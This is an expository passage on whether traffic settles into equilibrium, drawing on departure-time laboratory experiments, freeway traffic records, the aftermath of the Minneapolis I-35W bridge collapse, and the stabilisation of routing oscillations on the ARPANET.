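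### Choosing a departure time in the laboratory

Departure-time experiments matter most for stability, because the equilibrium in departure-time games is theoretically unstable under many adjustment rules. Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2008), in *Road traffic congestion and public information*, used a version of the bottleneck model with separate departure slots. They varied the cost of delay, the number of drivers and whether subjects saw past departure rates. None of these changes affected how well subjects coordinated, and travel costs were close to the equilibrium prediction in every treatment.

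A simple reinforcement model, in which people repeat choices that have worked well for them, described individual behaviour best. This would explain why information about other drivers' departures made no difference. According to the working-paper version of *Road Traffic Congestion and Public Information*, coordination failures were no more severe in the second study, which had four times as many drivers as the first.

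Average costs are a weak test of convergence, however. Suppose that the 6,000 commuters from the bridge example left home at a steady 83 cars a minute from 7:24 to 8:36. Their average cost would be 48 minutes, the same as at equilibrium. But the cost would be about 38 minutes for the commuter who arrived at 9:00 and 96 for the last one, so many people would have a strong reason to change their departure times. Subjects could go through a series of such patterns while their average cost stayed near the prediction.

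*The Coordination Problem in a Structural Model of Peak-Period Congestion* reports departures and travel costs from an experiment in which subjects chose between two routes and picked a departure time. As subjects gained experience, travel costs moved toward the equilibrium level, but the data still rejected the Nash equilibrium, and substantial fluctuations lasted until the end. Play therefore seems to have fluctuated around the equilibrium without reaching it.

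*Departure Times in Y-Shaped Traffic Networks with Multiple Bottlenecks* (Daniel, Gisches and Rapoport, 2009) used a large group to test the prediction that widening an upstream bottleneck can raise total travel costs. Such a test can show whether the equilibrium correctly predicts the effect of added road capacity, even if departures never settle. Liu et al. (2021) varied a bottleneck's capacity at random from round to round, which is closer to a real commute but makes it harder to isolate fluctuations that come from adjustment.

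### Group size, session length and stakes

Traffic in small groups fluctuates even if nobody overreacts. If each subject chooses independently, the standard deviation of a road's share of traffic is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. With the probabilities in the mixed equilibrium of Selten and colleagues, it is 11 percentage points for 18 subjects and 5.5 for 72. A cycle caused by everybody reacting to the same news would not shrink in this way. Repeating an experiment with a larger group is therefore a good way to distinguish such a cycle from random fluctuation, provided that the researchers compare traffic totals as well as average costs.

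Chance also complicates comparisons between networks. Wang, Guo and Huang (2021), in *Day-to-day route choice in networks with different sets for choice*, tested four networks and found that the user equilibrium was hard to sustain and participants were more likely to reach it when they had fewer routes. Some of this difference would appear without any learning. If 18 people choose routes at random, they split evenly 19% of the time between two identical routes but only 4% of the time among three.

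Wang and colleagues also found that participants switched routes more when they had more to choose from, and that the same adjustment model needed different parameter values in different networks. An estimate of how strongly people react in one network is therefore a poor basis for predicting whether traffic will be stable in another.

Short sessions can miss slow cycles. In the earlier calculation for the bridge, a disturbance took about 23 days to complete one cycle. If subjects reacted a fifth as fast, a cycle would take about 115 rounds, so an experiment with 20 or 30 rounds would cover only a fraction of it. Longer sessions cost more and may bore subjects.

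When students swap roads, the number on each road stays the same, so individual switching alone is not evidence against equilibrium. A researcher who counted only switches would conclude that almost every session was out of equilibrium.

The stakes are also much smaller than on a real commute. In the experiment by Selten and colleagues, one student too many on the side road made it five units slower than the main road, a difference worth 7.5 pfennigs. With so little money at stake, a student might switch out of curiosity or boredom. A commuter who risks being late for work has more reason to stay with a route that is good enough, but also more reason to react to a bad day.

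## Observed traffic and computer networks

Outside the laboratory nobody knows the equilibrium exactly, but long records of traffic look steady. Bar-Gera and colleagues cite four studies, published between 1995 and 2017, that found fairly similar traffic from day to day after allowing for the day of the week, the season and incidents such as crashes. They call this especially puzzling because they proved that no rule in a broad class brings departure times back to equilibrium.

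### How regular traffic is

Rakha and Van Aerde (1995), in *Statistical Analysis of Day-to-Day Variations in Real-Time Traffic Flow Data*, analysed 75 days of traffic measurements from the winter of 1992–93 on Interstate 4, a freeway through Orlando, Florida. Detectors at 24 points along 16 kilometres recorded flow and speed. For each detector and each five-minute interval, the researchers averaged the eastbound flow over 22 Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays without major incidents. They then calculated how much of each day's variation in flow this average pattern explained.

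| Day | Variation in flow that the average weekday explains |
|---|---|
| Tuesday to Thursday, no major incident | over 90% |
| Monday | over 90%, except on one day with an incident and faulty detectors |
| Friday | 75–90% |
| Saturday and Sunday | 0–60% |
| Thursday 5 November 1992, when an incident closed the road for over an hour and a half | 30% |

Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays did not differ significantly from one another. However, a score of 90% is easier to reach than it sounds, because the variation includes the difference between night and rush hour, and any day with a quiet night and a busy morning scores well. If the flow had a standard deviation of 600 vehicles per hour per lane over the whole day, a score of 90% would still allow a typical error of about 190 vehicles. The lanes carried about 2,000 an hour in the morning peak.

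Speeds varied much more than flows, so much that the average speed pattern could not be used to distinguish typical days from unusual ones. The day of the closure matched the pattern no worse than some ordinary weekdays did. Rakha and Van Aerde suggest that waves of slow traffic moved along the road at different rates each day, even though the overall flow was similar.

This difference matters for departure times. In the bridge example, 50 cars a minute cross from 7:24 to 9:24 whether or not the queue has its equilibrium length, so a detector on the bridge would record the same flow every day even if the waits changed. The theorem by Bar-Gera and colleagues concerns such states. Steady flow past a bottleneck is therefore weak evidence of a steady queue. Weather and minor incidents also change speeds, so the scattered speeds in Orlando are not evidence of instability.

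Weijermars and Van Berkum (2005), in *Analyzing highway flow patterns using cluster analysis*, used clustering to group days with similar flows. Working days fell into distinct, recurring patterns more easily than non-working days, and the groups of working days were clearer when the method used 15-minute flows instead of daily totals and peaks. Thomas, Weijermars and Van Berkum (2008), in *Variations in urban traffic volumes*, separated systematic variation from noise in a year of data from about 20 intersections with traffic lights in the Dutch town of Almelo.

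Grouping days by similarity ignores their order, which a test for cycles needs. If departure times followed a 23-working-day cycle, as in the earlier calculation for the bridge, the method could sort the cycle's phases into several recurring patterns. A 115-day cycle could be mistaken for a seasonal pattern. A more direct test would check whether an unusually long queue at 8:20 on one day predicts at which times the queue will be longer or shorter the next day.

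### Steady traffic away from equilibrium

Traffic can be the same every day without being at equilibrium. Suppose ten of the thirty drivers always take the direct road out of habit. It takes 55 minutes, five more than the bypass, and the number of drivers on each route never changes. Zhu and Levinson (2010), in *Traffic Flow and Road User Impacts of the Collapse of the I-35W Bridge*, cite Goodwin's 1977 argument that travellers do not weigh their choices carefully because of "a reluctance to upset an ordered and well-understood routine". Habit plays a larger part in a traffic pattern the longer the pattern lasts.

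Some of the regularity in observed traffic may also come from fixed working hours, since a commuter whose shift starts at 7:00 cannot respond to a shorter queue at 8:30. Differences between commuters may make the remaining fluctuations too small to notice, as in the simulations by Lamotte and Geroliminis with widely spread preferred arrival times.

An observer could tell these explanations apart by working out what drivers would gain by changing their route or departure time. This requires travel times for the options they did not choose, which traffic counts do not include. An observer could also look at what happens when something forces drivers out of their routine.

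### The collapse of a bridge in Minneapolis

The I-35W bridge over the Mississippi carried about 140,000 vehicle trips a day until it collapsed on the evening of 1 August 2007, killing thirteen people. The next day, the state turned a nearby road into a freeway as part of a detour. Traffic also gained a lane on the neighbouring I-94 bridge. A replacement bridge, very similar to the old one, opened on 18 September 2008. Drivers therefore had to adjust twice, first to losing a major link and then to getting it back.

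Zhu and Levinson counted the vehicles that entered five nested areas around the site between 6 and 10 in the morning. The largest area covers most of the metropolitan region.

| Approximate radius | Fall in traffic a week after the collapse | Afterwards | Change when the new bridge opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 miles | 67% | steady by 24 August, over 40% below the old level | doubled |
| 2.5 miles | 25% | back to the old level by 28 September | up 12% |
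| 5.5 miles | 6.5% | back to the old level by 24 August | up 2% |
| 8.5 and 15 miles | none notable | no notable change | none notable |

The total number of vehicles entering the freeways barely changed, so drivers were avoiding the area around the bridge even though it had spare capacity. Zhu and Levinson suggest that drivers perceived a risk there, which faded over time. They estimate that adjustment took about six weeks, although the second area took more than eight weeks to recover.

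Advance warning seems to matter. In April 2007 a burning fuel tanker brought down a freeway ramp near Oakland, California, and traffic around it dipped and recovered in a similar but milder way. In May 2007 Minnesota closed two miles of Highway 36 for construction, having informed the public in the months before. Traffic fell on the closed stretch but did not dip in the wider areas. Zhu and Levinson also cite a study by Clegg, who matched licence plates during road works in York, England, and found that drivers overreacted before settling down.

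When the new bridge opened, its traffic jumped in the first week and did not oscillate afterwards. Counts at 34 nearby detector stations settled within about a week.

Both episodes are evidence against persistent swings in route choice, where theory also gives the most reasons to expect convergence. They provide much less evidence about departure times. Zhu and Levinson counted traffic over four hours so that a longer rush would not distort the totals, but these totals also stay the same when drivers shift from 7:30 to 8:30. They considered traffic stable when it varied by less than five percentage points from week to week. Meeting this criterion shows that traffic had settled, but not that it had reached an equilibrium.

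### The old pattern did not return

After it opened, the new bridge carried 120,349 trips a day, 14% fewer than the old one. Eight months later, in May 2009, traffic was still 14% below its May 2007 level. On Highway 36, by contrast, traffic returned to within 6% of the previous year's level as soon as the road fully reopened.

Zhu and Levinson offer three possible reasons why some drivers did not return: they resisted changing again after one forced change, they had become familiar with other routes in more than 13 months, or the tragedy discouraged them. If the missing drivers had kept to their detours, the nearby bridges should have carried more traffic than before the collapse. In the counts that Zhu and Levinson report, however, traffic on six city-street bridges fell from about 134,000 trips a day before the collapse to 96,000 after the reopening, and the I-94 bridge carried about 1%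 less than before. Two other highway crossings carried more, but on one of them, Highway 55, the count had nearly doubled before the new bridge opened.

Some people had probably stopped crossing the river. Crossings fell by about 46,000 a day after the collapse and rose by only 20,000 after the reopening. According to streets.mn's *The Fall and Rise of the I-35W Mississippi River Bridge* (2012), people more likely replaced the lost trips with trips on their own side of the river than stopped making them. Demand had also changed for reasons unrelated to the bridge, such as fuel prices and the economy. Morning traffic into the five areas was typically 5–7% lower in October 2008 than two years earlier.

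Guo and Liu (2011), in *Bounded rationality and irreversible network change*, call a change to a network irreversible if undoing it does not restore the original equilibrium. They attribute this to drivers ignoring small time savings. Suppose the thirty drivers ignore any saving of up to three minutes, and the direct road, which has been carrying five cars, closes for a year. Everybody takes the bypass. When the direct road reopens, it takes 45 minutes while empty, so drivers start to return. They stop when two cars are on it, because it then takes 47 minutes and saves only three. The direct road now carries two cars instead of five, although neither the road nor the drivers have changed.

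Guo and Liu applied a day-to-day model of this kind to Minneapolis and its surroundings, and it reproduced the observed pattern reasonably well. The time savings were small, since Zhu and Levinson estimate that the new bridge saved travellers 3,500 hours a day across the region, or about two minutes per trip over the bridge. But a model in which drivers change only their routes must assign the missing drivers to other routes. The counts on the nearest bridges do not show them there, so drivers ignoring small savings may explain only part of the lost traffic.

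Unlike in the unstable cases in the earlier sections, traffic here settled quickly. However, a planner's forecast that treated the new bridge as a copy of the old one would have been too high by a sixth.

### When routers switch together

Researchers mostly have to infer how drivers adjust, but in a computer network the adjustment rule is a program, so engineers know it exactly and can replace it. The ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, began in 1969 with a rule similar to that of drivers who react to recent travel times. Each node, a computer that forwards packets of data, sent packets along the route with the lowest estimated delay.

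Under the original rule, the cost of a link was the length of its queue at one instant plus a constant. The estimates fluctuated quickly, and routes oscillated. In May 1979 the operators installed a new algorithm, in which each node stored a map of the whole network and calculated the shortest routes itself. The cost of a link became its measured delay, averaged over ten seconds.

This was much better, but it still failed when traffic was heavy. Khanna and Zinky (1989), in *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric*, illustrate the problem with two regions connected by two identical links, A and B. Suppose link A carries most of the traffic between them. Its queue grows, and the node at its end reports a long delay. All the other nodes receive this report and recalculate their routes at almost the same time, so most or all of the traffic moves to link B. In the next interval link B has the long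 delay, and the traffic moves back.

At any moment, only half of the capacity between the regions is in use. The swings also make nodes send more updates and recalculate routes more often, which uses capacity and computing time. This problem does not occur in light traffic because queues are a small part of the delay, so rerouting packets barely changes it. As in the two-route game with a fixed learning rate, higher demand makes the same rule unstable.

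### Bertsekas's analysis

Bertsekas (1979), in *Dynamic Behavior of Shortest Path Routing Algorithms for Communication Networks*, analysed this feedback when the new algorithm was nearly ready. In his model, nodes on a ring all send traffic to one destination, either clockwise or counterclockwise. At each update, every node picks the direction with the lower total cost, based on the flows since the last update. A dividing point then separates the nodes that send clockwise from those that send counterclockwise.

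In his example, 15 nodes send to a sixteenth. Each sends one unit, except the middle one, which sends a tiny amount ε. The cost of a link equals its flow. If ε is zero, an even split of seven units each way is an equilibrium and lasts forever. With any positive ε, however small, the flows are:

| Update | Clockwise | Counterclockwise |
|---|---|---|
| start | 7 | 7 + ε |
| 1 | 8 + ε | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 + ε |
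| 3 | 14 + ε | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 14 + ε |

After that, all the traffic changes direction at every update. Bertsekas proved that this always happens on a ring if an idle link has a routing weight of zero and the first update changes any routes.

Giving idle links a fixed cost can prevent routing from oscillating. Engineers had added such a cost, called the bias, to the original algorithm on heuristic grounds. To find how large the bias must be, Bertsekas spread the nodes continuously around a ring of length 1. This ring has exactly one equilibrium dividing point, and Bertsekas proved that the point minimizes a function identical to Beckmann's potential.

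Suppose that the dividing point is a small distance u from equilibrium. Let r be the traffic that starts per unit of length there, so that an amount ru goes the wrong way round. This makes one direction more expensive and the other cheaper. If S is the sum, around the ring, of the rates at which link costs rise with flow, the difference between the two directions changes by ruS. At the next update, the dividing point moves to where the directions cost the same. Links near it carry almost no traffic, so each unit of distance changes the difference by twice the bias b. The new deviation is therefore

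u′ = −(rS / 2b) × u.

The equilibrium is stable if rS is below 2b. For example, suppose the cost of a link is b plus its flow, and a total traffic of R starts evenly around the ring. Then r = R and S = 1, so b must be greater than R/2. The busiest links, next to the destination, carry R/2 at equilibrium, so the fixed cost of a link must be larger than the congestion cost on the busiest links. If b is R/4, each deviation is twice as large as the one before and in the opposite direction.

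A large bias makes nodes choose the route with the fewest links almost regardless of congestion, which defeats the purpose of measuring delay. Bertsekas showed that if each update uses link costs averaged over the last m routings, the required bias falls by a factor of m, though too much averaging slows convergence. A longer memory has the same stabilizing effect on drivers who respond to a running average of travel times. More complicated networks in which each node still uses a single route to each destination may have no equilibrium.

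### The metric that damped the swings

Bertsekas attributed the new algorithm's stability in early experiments largely to its built-in averaging. By 1987 it was clear that averaging was not enough to keep routing stable under heavy traffic. Nodes that disagree about link costs can send packets in loops, which made it risky to have nodes recalculate their routes at different times. Khanna and Zinky therefore kept the algorithm and changed only the costs that nodes report.

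Under the old metric, a heavily loaded line could have 20 times the cost of a lightly loaded line of the same speed. The revised metric, installed in July 1987, limits the ratio to three, so when all lines are of the same type, traffic never takes a detour of more than two extra links to avoid a busy one. On a standard line, the cost stays constant until the line is half full. The metric averages each new load estimate with earlier ones and limits each change in the reported cost to a little more than half the cost of an idle line. A line that has just come into service starts at its highest cost, so that traffic moves to it gradually.

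Khanna and Zinky estimated the effect from the network's topology and peak traffic. For a link that would be 75% full if every packet used the route with the fewest links, the reported cost under the old metric would be four times that of an idle link, and more than 90% of the link's traffic would leave. Under the revised metric, the cost would be twice that of an idle link, and less than 30% of the traffic would leave.

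Khanna and Zinky also traced how the reported cost and the traffic on an average link would change from one update to the next at full load. Under the old metric, traffic returned to equilibrium after a small disturbance, but a larger one made the link alternate between overloaded and idle. Under the revised metric, traffic could still oscillate around the equilibrium, but only within narrow limits. The equilibrium had also moved. Packets no longer always took the route with the shortest delay, which Khanna and Zinky accepted in exchange for better routes on average under heavy load.

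Between May and August 1987, the average round-trip delay at peak hours fell by 46%, from 635 to 339 milliseconds, although traffic grew by 13%. The number of packets lost to congestion dropped sharply. The comparison has no control group. Part of the gain came from a change in who was communicating with whom, since the shortest possible routes for the August traffic were 18% shorter than those for the May traffic. Khanna and Zinky attribute most of the improvement to the new metric, partly because packets also took fewer unnecessary detours. The routes packets took were 24% longer than the shortest possible ones in May and 14% longer in August.
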